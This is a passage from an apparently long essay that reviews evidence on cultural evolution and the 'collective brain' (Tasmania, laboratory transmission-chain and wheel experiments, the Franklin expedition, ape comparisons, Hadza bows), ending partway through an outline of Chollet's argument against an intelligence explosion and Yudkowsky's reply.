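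Henrich, Boyd and colleagues reply in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution* (2016). They mostly leave Tasmania for a separate paper and say that little in the theory depends on it. They also say that critics should consider everything people did with the bone tools, not just how hard the tools were to make. This is fair, because sewing a fitted garment is harder than sharpening a bone. But the evidence that Tasmanians once had such garments is indirect, so it can't establish that they lost a difficult skill.

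The two sides also disagree about what happens when skill declines. Vaesen and colleagues imagine people who catch 100 fish a day with nets. After an epidemic they become less skilled and catch only 90. They needn't give up their nets, since there are fewer people to feed, and they could practise more or trade for other food. Henrich and colleagues answer that some skills fail all at once. A group that forgets how to make bowstrings has no working bows, and what it knows about arrows becomes useless.

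Both are possible, and which is more realistic depends on the technology. The bowstring example suits tools with several parts that all have to work, but it is less helpful for bone points, which had only one part.

### Do people copy the best?

Vaesen and colleagues also object to the assumption that everyone copies the most skilled person. In simulations, population size made no difference to skill if people copied only their parents or whatever most others did. If people copied others at random, population size mattered only within a certain range. Several studies of small-scale societies report that people learn mainly from their parents.

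Henrich had considered part of this problem in 2004. In one version of his model, people copy the best person a fraction p of the time and their parents the rest of the time. This multiplies the whole formula by p, so change is slower but the threshold stays the same. The calculation assumes that people lose nothing, on average, when they learn from their parents. With ordinary losses, the threshold would be somewhat higher.

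Henrich and colleagues argue that the studies of small-scale societies support a mixture of the two, in which children learn first from their parents, then copy someone else if that person is clearly better. Powell's version of the model works this way and still links skill to population size. Among the Aka, foragers in central Africa, people say they learned most skills from a parent, but boys and young men also learn from great elephant hunters. In a study of food taboos in the Congo Basin, adults' taboos differed from those of their parents, even though people there tended to say they had learned from their parents.

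This answers the objection well. The model is useful as long as people tend to prefer better experts, even if they don't always find the best one. People who know more people are also more likely to meet someone much more skilled than their parents.

### What is left of the claim

Vaesen and colleagues count eight studies that tested population size against at least one other explanation, and only two support population size. Henrich and colleagues say that this tally counts very similar data three times, includes a paper with no test and ignores relevant work. For example, it omits a study of Polynesian languages which found that larger populations were more likely to gain new words and less likely to lose old ones. They also cite laboratory experiments that support their view, though *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* reports an experiment in which larger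 groups did worse.

Tasmania is therefore weak evidence for the collective brain. Only one loss is certain, and the lost tool was easy to make, so its loss can't show that a whole society became less skilled. The studies of Pacific islanders and farmers are better evidence that population and technology are connected, although they don't establish which caused the other. The link may be weaker among hunter-gatherers, or researchers may not have measured the right population.

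The model itself is harder to judge, because almost nobody has measured a and b for a real skill. In one exception, Bell estimated both values from the work of women in Tonga who were trying to recover a weaving technique that had disappeared after Europeans arrived. His results suggest that the women could easily lose the skill again if their teachers were not good enough. But much else in Tonga was changing when the technique first disappeared, so a shortage of experts may not have been the cause.

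More measurements of this kind would help to explain the cases that are hardest to fit to the model. *Population Size Does Not Predict Artifact Complexity* (Read, 2012) describes two Inuit groups, one of them in eastern Greenland, that had complex tools even though only a few hundred people were in contact with one another. Read thinks these groups contradict the model, and they do if their tools were as hard to copy as they look. But people who depended on those tools for survival may have taught and practised the skills so well that *a* was small enough for a few hundred learners to maintain them.

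## Groups in the laboratory: when more minds help and when they do not

Laboratory experiments can isolate the effect of group size in a way that a historical case like Tasmania can't. Psychologists randomly assign volunteers to larger or smaller groups and compare how much the groups improve at a task. If the larger groups improve more, the cause can't be a difference in climate, or better tools having fed a larger population.

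### Generations in an afternoon

In a transmission chain, one person makes something, such as a paper plane, and a second person looks at it before making another. A third person looks at the second plane, and so on, with each person representing a generation. To imitate a larger population, experimenters put several people in each generation and let every newcomer see the work of several predecessors, whom researchers call models. In the other common design, everyone in a group works at the same time and can look at the others' results while working.

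Derex, Edmiston and colleagues (2024) point out in *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs* that an hour-long laboratory experiment can't test whether a technique is beyond what one person could invent in a lifetime. People in a chain also often see a predecessor's solution only once, while a real apprentice may watch a master for years. Because the volunteers can already read and imitate when they arrive, these experiments can show how techniques improve but not where Heyes's gadgets come from.

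### Larger groups and better tools

In 2013 Maxime Derex and colleagues published an experiment that divided 366 male students into groups of two, four, eight or 16. Science News Explores' *Bigger groups make better tools* describes the procedure. The students watched a demonstration of how to make a tool, then played 15 rounds of a computer game in which they drew either a fairly simple arrowhead or a harder fishing net. The game scored each tool by how much food it would catch. Between rounds, players could see how their teammates ranked and study one teammate's design.

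Most players started with worse tools than the ones in the demonstration. By the end, groups of 8 and 16 had improved on the demonstrated arrowhead and stopped their nets from getting worse. Smaller groups did neither. Groups of 16 did about as well as groups of 8, so the benefit of size may level off quickly.

Larger groups were also more likely to keep making both tools, which could have happened even if their members learned no better than those of smaller groups. As long as one member keeps up a skill, others can learn it again. *Derex et al. reply* (2014) estimates that a player alone would have had an 80% chance of making the simple tool in the last round. If players chose independently, both members of a pair would abandon the net 64% of the time, but all 16 members of the largest groups only about 3%.

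In *Group size and cultural complexity*, Andersson and Read (2014) reanalysed the data and concluded that larger groups did worse. They inferred players' ability from the number of groups that gave up the net. Derex replied that this inference works only if teammates don't influence one another, and in this game they did. When he looked at individual players, those in larger groups were somewhat more likely to make nets, but the difference was not statistically significant. The experiment is therefore good evidence that large groups preserve difficult skills, but weak evidence that each member is more likely to master one.

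Muthukrishna and Henrich, who was not involved in the experiment, both drew the lesson that it is better to be social than smart. The experiment can't support that comparison, because it varied group size but not the players' ability.

### One model or five

In 2014, Muthukrishna, Henrich and two colleagues ran experiments with chains of ten generations of participants. In the first experiment, people new to the task had to recreate a complicated picture with image-editing software, then leave a screenshot and written instructions for the next generation. Some learners could consult the materials left by five people from the previous generation, and others could consult those of only one. The pictures improved over the generations only when learners had five people to learn from. By the tenth generation, everyone in that group did better than everyone who had learned from one person.

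The second experiment was closer to what Henrich thinks happened in Tasmania. The team trained the first generation to tie knots expertly. The skill then decayed, and it decayed faster when each learner had only one person to learn from.

In Henrich's formula, larger groups do better because their best member is further ahead and everyone copies that person. The learners in the picture experiment relied on the best performer, but they also took ideas from the next three. A jigsaw experiment by Kempe and Mesoudi, described in *Children's use of social information from multiple models* (Wilks, Atkinson and Caldwell, 2022), shows why learning from several people can help. People worked on a 100-piece puzzle after seeing the attempts of one or three predecessors. Results improved over four generations only for those who saw three. Three half-finished puzzles have different pieces joined together,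 so a newcomer can assemble more than any one predecessor did.

Henrich's formula contains nothing like this. Derex and Mesoudi, in *Cumulative Cultural Evolution within Evolving Population Structures*, count five experiments from four research groups in which group size helped, but they warn that most of these experiments differ from the theoretical models they are meant to test. The experiments support the general claim that having more people to learn from can help, but they provide less evidence about whether the formula correctly describes how it helps.

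### When four models are worse than one

In *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution*, Nicolas Fay and colleagues did not let learners choose which examples to study, so they could not skip the bad ones. The researchers had 543 students at the University of Western Australia make paper planes and measured how far each plane flew. In chains of eight generations, each student looked at the planes of one, two or four people from the previous generation, with 90 seconds per plane, and then built a single plane.

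With one model, planes in the eighth generation flew 1.21 metres further than planes in the first. With two models they flew 0.22 metres further, and with four they flew 0.23 metres less, but Fay's team could not distinguish either change from zero. Planes improved less with more models even though the students saw a greater variety of planes and the best plane in the first generation was better.

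Fay and colleagues suspected that the students had too much to remember. People can hold about four items in mind, and each plane added at least three: its design, how to fold it and how far it flew. To check, the researchers had two judges rate how closely planes resembled those of the previous generation. However many planes they had seen, students stayed closer to the ones that had flown further, so they were trying to copy the best. But the more planes they had seen, the less closely they copied overall.

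This is consistent with the explanation but doesn't establish it. A student who perfectly copies one of four different planes will make a plane that doesn't look much like the other three, so average resemblance would fall even if nobody forgot anything. Planes in the larger populations also had more folds. Some students may have combined several designs into one that was harder to make.

Derex and Mesoudi object that Henrich's model assumes learners choose whom to copy, which this experiment prevented. That is a good defence of the model, but the experiment still shows how much of the benefit of a larger population depends on that choice. A larger population contains better experts but also more people who aren't worth copying. If learners have to give everyone equal attention, the second effect can cancel the first.

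An earlier plane experiment by Caldwell and Millen had a similar result. According to Wilks and colleagues, planes improved over generations with one or two models but not with three.

### Keeping groups apart

Learners who choose well can still run into the problem that stalled the electric car, with everyone copying the same early success.

Derex and Boyd (2016), in *Partial connectivity increases cultural accumulation within groups*, tested this with 144 students in Montpellier, in 24 groups of six. Each player had 72 attempts to make a remedy for a virtual virus by combining three ingredients at a time. The six starting ingredients allowed 56 combinations, two of which each produced a new and better ingredient. These two ingredients opened separate paths, A and B, each leading to further ingredients. A player who reached the third new ingredient on one path could progress further only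 by combining it with the third from the other.

In half the groups, all six players saw one another's results after every attempt. In the other half, the players worked in three pairs and saw only their partner's results for the first 36 attempts. After that, players took turns visiting another pair for three attempts and then returning to their own.

| Result after 72 attempts | Fully connected groups | Partly connected groups |
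|---|---|---|
| Found the third ingredient on path A | 50% | 91.7% |
| Found the third ingredient on path B | 33.3% | 66.7% |
| Found both | 0% | 58.3% |

All seven of the groups that found both went on to combine them.

The fully connected groups were ahead at first, because good ideas reached everyone quickly. In almost 70% of cases, players took up a useful new ingredient within two attempts of its discovery. But once a group was partway down path A, anyone who went back to start path B would score worse for a while, so nobody did. On average, these groups made their best remedy after only 35 attempts and did not improve on it afterwards.

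Separating the pairs allowed them to take different paths but did not guarantee that they would. In three of the five partly connected groups that failed, all three pairs happened to choose the same path. In the other two, pairs started on different paths, but the visits led those who were behind to abandon theirs, and the whole group ended up on the same path.

Derex and Boyd designed a task that required players to combine two paths, and a different task can give a different result. In an experiment by Winter Mason and Duncan Watts, players searched a map for the most rewarding spot and could jump anywhere at any time. Better-connected groups did better, since a player stuck in a poor area could leave it in one move. Derex and Boyd argue that technology is seldom like this, because most inventions depend on earlier ones.

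Their own task also left out the loss of skills, because players could look up how to make any ingredient that they or their partners had found. In a real village, isolation might preserve an unusual way of making boats, or it might let the skill die out. In models that include both effects, which Derex and Mesoudi review, culture accumulates fastest at an intermediate level of contact. That level probably depends on the skill. A technique that takes years to learn may spread only where people see many demonstrations, while one that is easy to learn and judge can spread through an occasional visitor.

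Human societies have a structure that might strike this balance. In two hunter-gatherer populations, people interact with more than 300 adults of their own sex over a lifetime, compared with about 20 for a male chimpanzee. These contacts are spread over many small groups. In one simulation, such networks sped up innovation, but the simulation left out the loss of skills, and this omission makes separation between groups look better than it is.

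### Learning whom to copy

Since so much depends on whom people copy, it matters where those preferences come from. Muthukrishna and Henrich attribute many of them to natural selection, while Heyes thinks ordinary learning can explain most. She also argues that people follow explicit rules they learn from one another, such as asking someone young for help with a new device. People who can put a rule into words can also teach it, argue about it, or drop it when it stops working.

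Evidence from Fiji shows that people outside the laboratory are also selective about whom they learn from. Henrich and James Broesch asked villagers whom they would go to for advice about fishing, yams and medicinal plants. The villagers favoured people they considered successful or knowledgeable. Derex and Boyd note that coming from the same village also doubled a person's chances of being chosen. This preference for neighbours could help to keep villages different from one another, much as the pairs in the remedy game stayed different. But we can't tell from the survey whether the villagers inherited a bias towards experts or had heard since childhood who grew the best yams.

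A comparison between China and Britain supports Heyes better. Alex Mesoudi and colleagues (2015) gave people a design task that they could solve alone or by copying others. People in mainland China copied more than British people, while people in Hong Kong and Chinese immigrants in Britain behaved much like the British. Genetic differences explain this pattern poorly, because the immigrants differed from people in China mainly in where they lived. So surroundings seem to affect how much people rely on others. The experiment did not show that anyone was following a rule they could state, or that anyone had taught it to them.

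Laboratory studies also find that people use prestige sensibly. Derex, Edmiston and colleagues cite experiments in which participants copied prestigious people only when prestige was associated with success and they couldn't observe that success directly. Either an explicit rule or an evolved preference that adjusts to experience would produce this behaviour. The evidence suggests that people learn at least part of how they choose whom to copy, which is less than Heyes claims. Even if they learn only part of it, a population could get more out of the same number of minds by teaching its members to choose better.

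### The cost of dividing the work

Larger groups usually put in more total hours of work, and most experiments don't correct for that advantage. Derex, Edmiston and colleagues did, using a game in which 570 people combined items to invent tools, then used the tools to build virtual totem poles. Some played in chains of four, for 25 minutes each, and some in groups of two or four. Others played alone, including some who came back for four 25-minute sessions on separate days. Later generations in the chains scored higher than earlier ones, and groups of four did better than groups of two, as other researchers had found. But when total time was equal, people who worked alone over several sessions easily beat both the chains and the groups.

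The chains lost time at each handover. Newcomers received the recipe for every tool their predecessors had invented, but had to remake the tools before using them. By the fourth session, people in chains spent an average of 8.7 minutes catching up. People returning to their own work needed only 3.2 minutes, even though the returning players had more tools to remake. The recipes were complete, so the difference came from what returning players had learned through practice and from their own failures. This is a problem for the location claim, because part of the ability stayed in the person even when all the successful recipes were recorded.

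The groups had no handovers, but their members spent time watching one another and solving the same problems. In pairs, 45% of the combinations a player tried were new to the group, compared with only 34% in groups of four.

None of this makes a society worse than a person, because a society doesn't have to fit its work into one person's hours, but the number of minds is only one of the things that matter. *Paradox of diversity in the collective brain* similarly argues that accurate copying and a variety of ideas can each harm innovation as well as help it. These experiments suggest that extra people raise performance if learners can recognise good work and ignore the rest, and if they have the time and memory to absorb it. The extra people also need something to contribute, such as a difficult skill that a smaller group would lose or a different approach that others can combine with their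 own, and the benefit has to outweigh the time everyone spends keeping up with everyone else.

Some of these conditions depend on the individual mind. Wilks and colleagues had children aged five to ten watch two people in turn search a three-by-three grid for rewards. Each person revealed different good and bad squares, and then the child searched. When the children had to remember what they had seen, or apply it to a grid in a different place, the youngest could not make full use of the second person's search. Five-year-olds and ten-year-olds differ in more than memory, so the study doesn't isolate the cause. But it suggests that better minds can learn more from the same people. If so, improving individual minds and adding more of them would reinforce each other.

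## Lost explorers, apes and a rolling wheel: what individual reasoning adds

Better minds may learn more from other people, but that leaves open how much people can work out on their own. In debating this, psychologists and anthropologists have proposed two "niches", or ways of life to which natural selection has adapted humans.

The psychologist Steven Pinker argues that humans occupy a "cognitive niche". Plants and animals protect themselves with poisons, shells and speed, and they need many generations to evolve new defences. Humans can overcome a defence within a lifetime by reasoning about cause and effect to devise a trap or a way to remove the poison. Pinker thinks this ability evolved together with language and cooperation, because an idea is worth more to people who can share it.

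In 2011 Robert Boyd, Peter Richerson and Joseph Henrich proposed the cultural niche instead. They argued that even hunter-gatherers depend on techniques too complicated for anyone to work out alone. People survive by learning these techniques from others, often without knowing why they work.

The two positions are closer than their labels suggest. Henrich and Muthukrishna treat Pinker as a believer in the lone inventor, quoting his remark that someone "knuckles down, racks his brain, musters his ingenuity" and makes something new. But the inventor Pinker describes also talks to his neighbours. On the other side, *The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages* describes individual intelligence as one of the forces behind cultural evolution. Fairly weak reasoning, applied by many people over many generations, can produce better designs than any genius could. Both sides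 therefore accept that reasoning contributes something, but the location claim requires that it contribute little.

### Franklin's men on King William Island

In 1845 Sir John Franklin led 128 officers and men of the Royal Navy into the Arctic to complete the discovery of a northwest passage. Three men died in the first winter. In September 1846, according to *Franklin expedition lead exposure*, ice trapped both ships off King William Island and held them until April 1848. The 105 surviving men then set out on foot for a trading post on the mainland. All of them died, and cut marks on their bones show that some ate their dead companions.

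In *The Secret of Our Success*, Henrich asks why Franklin's men starved where the Netsilik Inuit had raised families for generations. In winter the Netsilik lived largely on seals, which they caught at the breathing holes seals keep open in the ice. A hunter had to find a hole, check that a seal still used it, work out from the hole's shape where to strike, and wait for a slight movement that showed the seal had come up. He needed a harpoon whose head came off in the animal and stayed tied to a line. His family needed fur clothing, snow houses and lamps that burned seal fat. Franklin's men had large brains, good equipment and every reason to try, but they did not reinvent this way of life. Henrich told Harvard Magazine that stranded Europeans often couldn't find food or make clothes where local people had managed for thousands of years.

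The men had other problems too. *Cannibalism*, a review of the medical and legal issues, lists lead poisoning from soldered food tins, botulism and scurvy among the proposed causes of the disaster. Researchers have found high levels of lead in the men's remains, although it is uncertain how much harm it did. Any of these illnesses would have made it harder for the men to invent ways to survive. There were also 105 men to feed, far more than in a Netsilik hunting group, so even skilled hunters might have struggled. And as long as the ships had stores, the crew had little reason to learn to catch seals.

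Another of Henrich's examples avoids some of these difficulties. In 1854 Lieutenant Isaac Strain led 27 men into the forests of Panama, ignoring the advice of the local Cuna. The party was small and the forest was full of food. But when their only fishhook broke, they couldn't make a working replacement, and they poisoned themselves with unfamiliar plants and animals. Six died before a British party with Cuna guides rescued the rest. Henrich concludes that monkeys from somewhere else would beat humans in a survival contest in that forest.

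The Norwegian explorer Roald Amundsen did much better in the Arctic, with help from willing Inuit teachers. He and a crew of six spent two years on King William Island in the early 1900s. *The Changing Landscape of Arctic Traditional Food* (Lougheed, 2010) reports that Amundsen credited his success at the South Pole in 1911 to what he had learned from Inuit there. On that expedition, his men ate fresh seal and penguin, which helped protect them from scurvy. Franklin's crews had been stuck in the ice off the same island for about 19 months, so lack of time probably explains less of the difference than Amundsen's small crew and his teachers.

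These stories are excellent evidence for the origin claim but much worse evidence for the location claim, because Amundsen took what he had learned to a continent where nobody lived. He still relied on his companions, dogs and supplies, but he no longer needed Inuit society around him. The people in these stories also had similar ability and differed in what they knew, so we can't learn from them what difference greater ability would make.

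### Toddlers, chimpanzees and orangutans

Comparing humans with other apes addresses ability more directly. Esther Herrmann and colleagues (2007) gave 16 tasks to 105 children aged about two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. The physical tasks tested how well the children and apes tracked hidden objects, compared quantities and understood simple causes. The social tasks included copying a solution, following someone's gaze and understanding what someone was trying to do.

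| Average correct | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical tasks | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| Social tasks | 74% | 36% | 33% |

Chimpanzees succeeded far more often than the children on one task, using a stick to reach a reward. The children's largest advantage was in social learning, where many of them copied the demonstrated solution every time and most apes never did. Herrmann's team concluded that humans have evolved special skills for learning from others, rather than greater intelligence of every kind. Henrich uses the result to make the same argument.

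Frans de Waal and three other primatologists objected that the comparison was unfair because the children watched a member of their own species and the apes didn't. Humans also ran the physical tasks, where the chimpanzees did as well as the children, so general discomfort with people can't explain the whole difference. But the difference in species may matter more when the task is to copy the human.

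The subjects' ages also matter. The chimpanzees were between three and 21 years old, while the children had most of their mental growth ahead of them. Victoria Wobber, Herrmann and colleagues (2014) compared children aged two to four with chimpanzees and bonobos of the same ages. At two, children and apes were about equally good at physical tasks. By four, the children were ahead, and the apes had hardly improved. The children were better at social tasks from the start, and their lead grew.

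So equal scores at two and a half do not mean that humans and chimpanzees are equally good at physical reasoning. The later results also don't show how much of the children's advantage comes from inherited ability and how much from upbringing, because a four-year-old has had two more years of brain growth and two more years of toys, conversation and help. Heyes would add that even the youngest children had spent their lives among people who talked to them and copied them. The gap between humans and chimpanzees comes up again in the dispute over Chollet's essay.

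### A faster wheel

If people can improve technology without understanding it, knowledge could build up in a population whose members are not especially good at reasoning. In 2019 Maxime Derex, Jean-François Bonnefon, Robert Boyd and Alex Mesoudi published an experiment that tested this with French university students.

The students had to make a wheel roll down a one-metre track as fast as possible. The wheel had four spokes, each with a weight that they could set at any of 12 positions, giving 20,736 possible arrangements. Its speed depended on two things: it was easier to set spinning with the weights close to the hub, and it got a better push at the start with more weight high up and on the downhill side. Scientific American's *Humans Can Improve Technology without Really Understanding It* quotes the psychologist Rachel Kendal, who warned that even physics and engineering students did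 not find this intuitive.

Each of the 14 chains had five students, and each student had five attempts. Students after the first could see their predecessor's last two arrangements and how fast the wheel had rolled with each. Afterwards, everyone predicted which wheel would be faster in each of ten pairs.

The average speed on a student's last attempt rose from 123.6 metres per hour in the first generation to 145.7 in the fifth. The best possible speed was about 154, so students closed roughly 70% of the gap over four handovers. But their understanding did not improve. The average test score was 4.6 out of 10 in the first generation and 4.5 in the fifth.

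In another 14 chains, students could also write down a theory of how the wheel worked and pass it on. Their wheels got no faster than those in the other chains. Most theories covered only one of the two factors or neither. Students who inherited a theory about one factor understood that factor better but the other one worse, apparently because the theory led them to try fewer arrangements that would have taught them about the other.

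This shows that a design can improve a good deal while people's ability to explain it stays the same, but not that reasoning was useless. Even beginners tended to put extra weight where it would help the wheel start, and Derex and colleagues acknowledge that such intuitions probably sped up the improvement.

### Did the test miss what people knew?

A team in Lyon that included François Osiurak and Emanuelle Reynaud was then preparing an article defending the opposite view. Osiurak and Reynaud argued in it that researchers had concentrated on social skills such as teaching and imitation, and had neglected people's ability to reason about the physical world, which they call technical reasoning. It need not involve words, so someone may have a good sense of how a tool will behave without being able to explain it.

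The team describes its response in *Technical reasoning is important to avoid reinventing the wheel*, on Springer Nature Communities. The original test offered three answers for each pair of wheels: the first wheel, the second wheel or no difference. "No difference" was always wrong. If students assumed that each answer would be right about equally often, they would have chosen it for about a third of the questions and might have lost marks as a result.

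The Lyon team built its own wheel and replaced the test with two longer ones that had no misleading answer. This time, understanding rose along with speed. The criticism of the original test is reasonable. But a misleading answer would have lowered scores in every generation, so it doesn't fully explain why the original scores failed to rise. The longer tests may have been better at detecting a small improvement.

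In *Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment*, Högberg, Lombard and colleagues (2024) ran a third version with 90 people in Gothenburg, and wheels again got faster. Scores on the ten-question test rose only slightly and were unrelated to wheel speed. But the researchers also graded the theories that participants wrote for their successors. These improved over the first four generations, and better theories were associated with faster wheels.

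Högberg and colleagues conclude that the test measured the wrong thing, because participants practised building wheels and then had to compare pictures of them. They may be right, but their own measure also has a weakness. Participants could read the previous person's theory before writing their own, so a theory could improve in the same way as a wheel, through copying and small changes. If both improve over time, better theories will tend to accompany better wheels even if neither improves the other.

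They also doubt that any version of the experiment can reveal much about human evolution. Participants set the weights on a computer while an experimenter adjusted the real wheel, and some hardly noticed it in front of them. Hunters, by contrast, handle their bows from childhood and depend on them for food.

### Taking away the pattern

All three experiments measured understanding and looked for a connection with speed. Saral, Ibáñez de Aldecoa and Derex, in *The roles of cultural transmission and causal reasoning in the cultural evolution*, instead changed how much there was to understand. Their 900 participants, in chains of five, did one of three tasks:

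- Some adjusted the weights on a simulated wheel and watched it roll.
- Some moved four sliders without knowing that the sliders represented a wheel. The settings earned the same amounts of money as before, so there was still a pattern to discover.
- Some moved sliders whose settings had randomly assigned payoffs. There was no pattern, and people could only keep settings that happened to pay well.

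Earnings rose over the generations in every group, including the one with no pattern to understand, so copying what works is enough to produce some improvement. But people earned more when there was a pattern. In the first experiment, where the best setting paid 40 pence, they earned about 11 pence more per attempt.

Part of that advantage was luck, because beginners like symmetrical settings and these happened to pay well on the wheel. In a second experiment, the researchers removed the reward for symmetry by making one weight heavier and asking for the slowest wheel that would still roll to the end. The pattern then added about 3.9 pence per attempt. Without it, chains gained about one penny per generation, so being able to reason about the task added roughly as much as four handovers.

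The advantage came mainly in the first three generations. After that, the most promising settings were close to ones that stopped the wheel from rolling, and a rough idea of what worked was no longer enough to tell them apart. A more precise understanding might have kept helping, but the experiment could not test that. Chains with one person per generation also limit what copying can achieve, because a single careless participant can lose a good design. In a larger population, copying might matter more relative to reasoning.

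The people who could see the wheel did no better than those who had only sliders. This is some evidence against the view that people have a special faculty for reasoning about physical things. Heyes, in *The cognitive reality of causal understanding*, had already asked whether technical reasoning is a distinct way of thinking or ordinary reasoning applied to tools. Brain scans that show particular areas at work during tool use can't settle this, because general-purpose thinking also has to happen somewhere in the brain.

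She adds that if technical reasoning is distinct, it could be an instinct or a gadget. She notes that children in Vanuatu copy the unnecessary steps in a demonstration more faithfully than children in the United States. Culture may affect how people reason about tools. Alternatively, all children may reason the same way, with culture affecting when they set that reasoning aside and copy.

### What Hadza bow-makers know

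The Hadza of northern Tanzania offer a test outside the laboratory. Boys as young as three imitate their elders' bow-making, over 95% of men own a bow, and hunters use bows to get most of the community's meat. Arizona State University's *Researchers take aim at the evolution of traditional technologies* (2021) describes how Jacob Harris and Brian Wood interviewed 64 skilled bow-makers, aged 15 to 77, from five camps. The researchers asked, for example, whether an arrow would fly faster if the bow were harder to draw, or if the string sat further from the wood.

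Harris, Boyd and Wood compared the men's answers with engineering research and found that the men understood some of these trade-offs but not others. Older men did not know more than younger ones, and no group of experts stood out. Some features of the bows seemed to follow custom rather than attempts to improve performance. Yet Harris calls the Hadza bow an elegant solution to an exceptionally complex problem.

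The study partly supports the cultural niche theory. Harris says the two theories need not exclude each other, since some features of the equipment did seem to depend on understanding. An interview may also miss practical knowledge, because someone who can feel that a bow is too stiff may not be able to predict the effect of stiffness when asked.

Some techniques work without any such feeling. Bitter manioc, a root crop, contains cyanide, and people soak and toast it to make it safe. Skipping a step can leave too little cyanide to taste but enough to cause serious illness over the years. A clever cook who dropped the steps that seemed pointless could harm her family, so following tradition is safer here than experimenting.

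That is true only while conditions stay the same. *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* points out that people who don't know why a technique works will have trouble adapting it when the usual materials run out or the task changes. Franklin's men faced an extreme form of this problem, since almost nothing they knew about getting food worked on the ice.

### Refining a technique and using a new effect

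In *Human cumulative culture and the exploitation of natural phenomena*, Derex (2022) argues that researchers have been treating two processes as one. In what he calls Type I cumulative culture, people refine a technique that relies on a fixed set of natural effects. In Type II, they start using a new effect.

Some chimpanzees make crude spears by biting the ends of branches. They might bite better points with practice, but biting crushes and dampens the fibres, which limits how sharp the spear can be. A stone flake cuts the fibres cleanly, so it can make a sharper point. People can then refine their cutting until the tip becomes so thin that it breaks. To go further, they have to use another effect, such as fire hardening wood. Each time, Type I reaches a limit that Type II then raises.

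Refinement may require very little understanding. Pairs of homing pigeons find shorter routes over artificial generations, in which experimenters repeatedly replace the more experienced bird with a new one. Violin makers took centuries to change the instrument's sound holes from circles to the modern *f* shape, which doubled the efficiency with which air carries the sound. The change was slow enough to have come from small copying errors, if makers kept copying the instruments that sounded more powerful. Improvement in the wheel experiments may also have required little understanding, because the best arrangement was available from the start and a beginner could have found it by luck.

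Animals and people also discover some new effects by luck. An animal that cracks nuts with stones may produce a sharp flake by accident, and people who keep a fire going will eventually find out what heat does to food. Such discoveries bring an immediate reward, so simple learning can be enough to make the animal or person repeat them.

A bow is different. Anyone who plays with a branch will notice that it springs back when bent, but that alone doesn't get them any food. To make a weapon, someone has to realize that the spring in the wood could throw something, then spend time on versions that don't work yet. Derex thinks this requires the ability to imagine a future use for an object, reason about causes and pursue a distant goal. Without these abilities, he says, nobody would go through all the steps of making a bow, however much time they had.

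This argument is plausible, but there is little direct evidence for it. Saral and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments cover only refinement. The understanding required may also be quite shallow. Engineers who knew what steam could do, but not why, built working steam engines before anyone had a theory of thermodynamics, and the engines helped scientists develop one.

Derex does not think reasoning replaces the collective brain. Each new effect adds to what the next generation has to learn, until no one can master it all and people have to divide the work. He cites a study which found that the average Hollywood film crew grew from about eight people in the 1910s to about 604 in the 2000s.

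If he is right, better reasoning matters most for the kind of progress that has no fixed limit. That would weaken the wheel experiments as evidence for the bottleneck claim, since they measured the kind of progress that depends least on reasoning.

### How the group makes its members smarter

Henrich and Muthukrishna argue that the ability to reason is partly a product of the collective brain. They use "smarter" to mean better able to solve the problems of one's own society and surroundings. By that standard, Franklin's officers were smart in England but not on King William Island.

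Some of the help comes from objects that embody an idea, such as the wheel. People may have invented it only once, for carts and pottery, but anyone who had seen one could reuse the idea in a mill or a clock. Words also help. Russian has separate basic words for light and dark blue, and Russian speakers are quicker than English speakers to tell such shades apart. Foraging peoples in Bolivia and Malaysia have rich vocabularies for smells and are unusually good at identifying them.

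Abilities can also fade when a society stops cultivating them. For example, children who go to school become less skilled at finding their way through a forest. Henrich and Muthukrishna count the rise in IQ scores over the past century among the gains, and attribute much of it to schooling.

People keep many of these abilities when they leave home, just as they keep literacy. The location claim is more convincing for knowledge divided among people. Henrich and Muthukrishna cite experiments in which adults in the United States and China thought they understood something better merely because someone else in their group understood it. They also cite research showing that countries rarely succeed in a new industry unless they already have related ones, because people can learn much of the necessary skill only by working beside someone who has it.

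Even that kind of skill depends on particular people. In 1924 the United States sharply restricted immigration from eastern and southern Europe. According to work that Henrich and Muthukrishna cite, patenting then fell by two-thirds in the 36 fields to which eastern Europeans had contributed, and patenting by native-born Americans fell by 62%. The country still had its libraries, laboratories and earlier patents, but its native-born inventors produced less without the newcomers.

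## Chollet's argument that civilization is already the self-improving system

After the United States restricted immigration in 1924, native-born inventors produced less, although their brains had not changed. The AI researcher François Chollet thinks that intelligence in general depends on its surroundings in this way. His 2017 essay *The impossibility of intelligence explosion* uses this idea to argue against the possibility of a "seed AI", a program slightly better than people at solving problems of every kind. Such a program would design a better one, which would design a better one still, until machines were far more intelligent than humans.

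Eliezer Yudkowsky, who coined the term "seed AI" and co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, answered the essay passage by passage in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). He tries to show only that Chollet's arguments fail to rule out an intelligence explosion, not that one will happen.

### The argument in five steps

Crivello, in *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*, another critical response, reproduces Chollet's own summary. Together with the passages that Yudkowsky quotes, it gives this argument:

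1. Intelligence depends on its situation. A brain needs a suitable body, upbringing and culture, and "a smart human raised in the jungle is but a hairless ape". This is largely an origin claim. The research on reading and on Nicaraguan signers supports it, because people lacked these abilities until others helped them to learn.
2. Most human intelligence lies outside the brain, in books, computers, mathematics and other people. Chollet suggests that a scientist's own thinking may matter little more to a breakthrough than one transistor does to a chip. This is the location claim. Collective brains give it some support, but people such as Amundsen took their skills with them.
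3. Civilization already improves itself, because people use knowledge and tools to make better knowledge and tools. This is a claim about history, and both Heyes and Henrich would accept it. Heyes would add that culture has improved the learners too.
4. Progress has been roughly linear, because other parts of the system hold back whichever part improves. This is a bottleneck claim. Henrich's model gives it some support, since a population of fixed size and ability gains the same amount of skill in every generation.
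5. Better artificial brains will therefore not change the pace. This is the bottleneck claim in full. Henrich's model counts against it, because both more learners and better learners speed up progress.

Chollet compares improving a brain to speeding up a factory's conveyor belt, which doesn't increase output if the machines along the belt can't keep up. The comparison helps only if we know what the bottleneck is.

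### General intelligence and a biased coin

Chollet first argues from the "no free lunch" theorem, which shows that no problem-solving method beats random guessing on average across all possible problems. He concludes that general intelligence does not exist.

Yudkowsky replies that most of those possible problems have no pattern, whereas the real world is full of patterns. He illustrates this with ways of predicting a coin that may be biased. One method always gives heads a 73% chance. Another, Laplace's rule of succession, learns from experience. After h heads and t tails, it puts the chance of another head at:

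(h + 1) / (h + t + 2)

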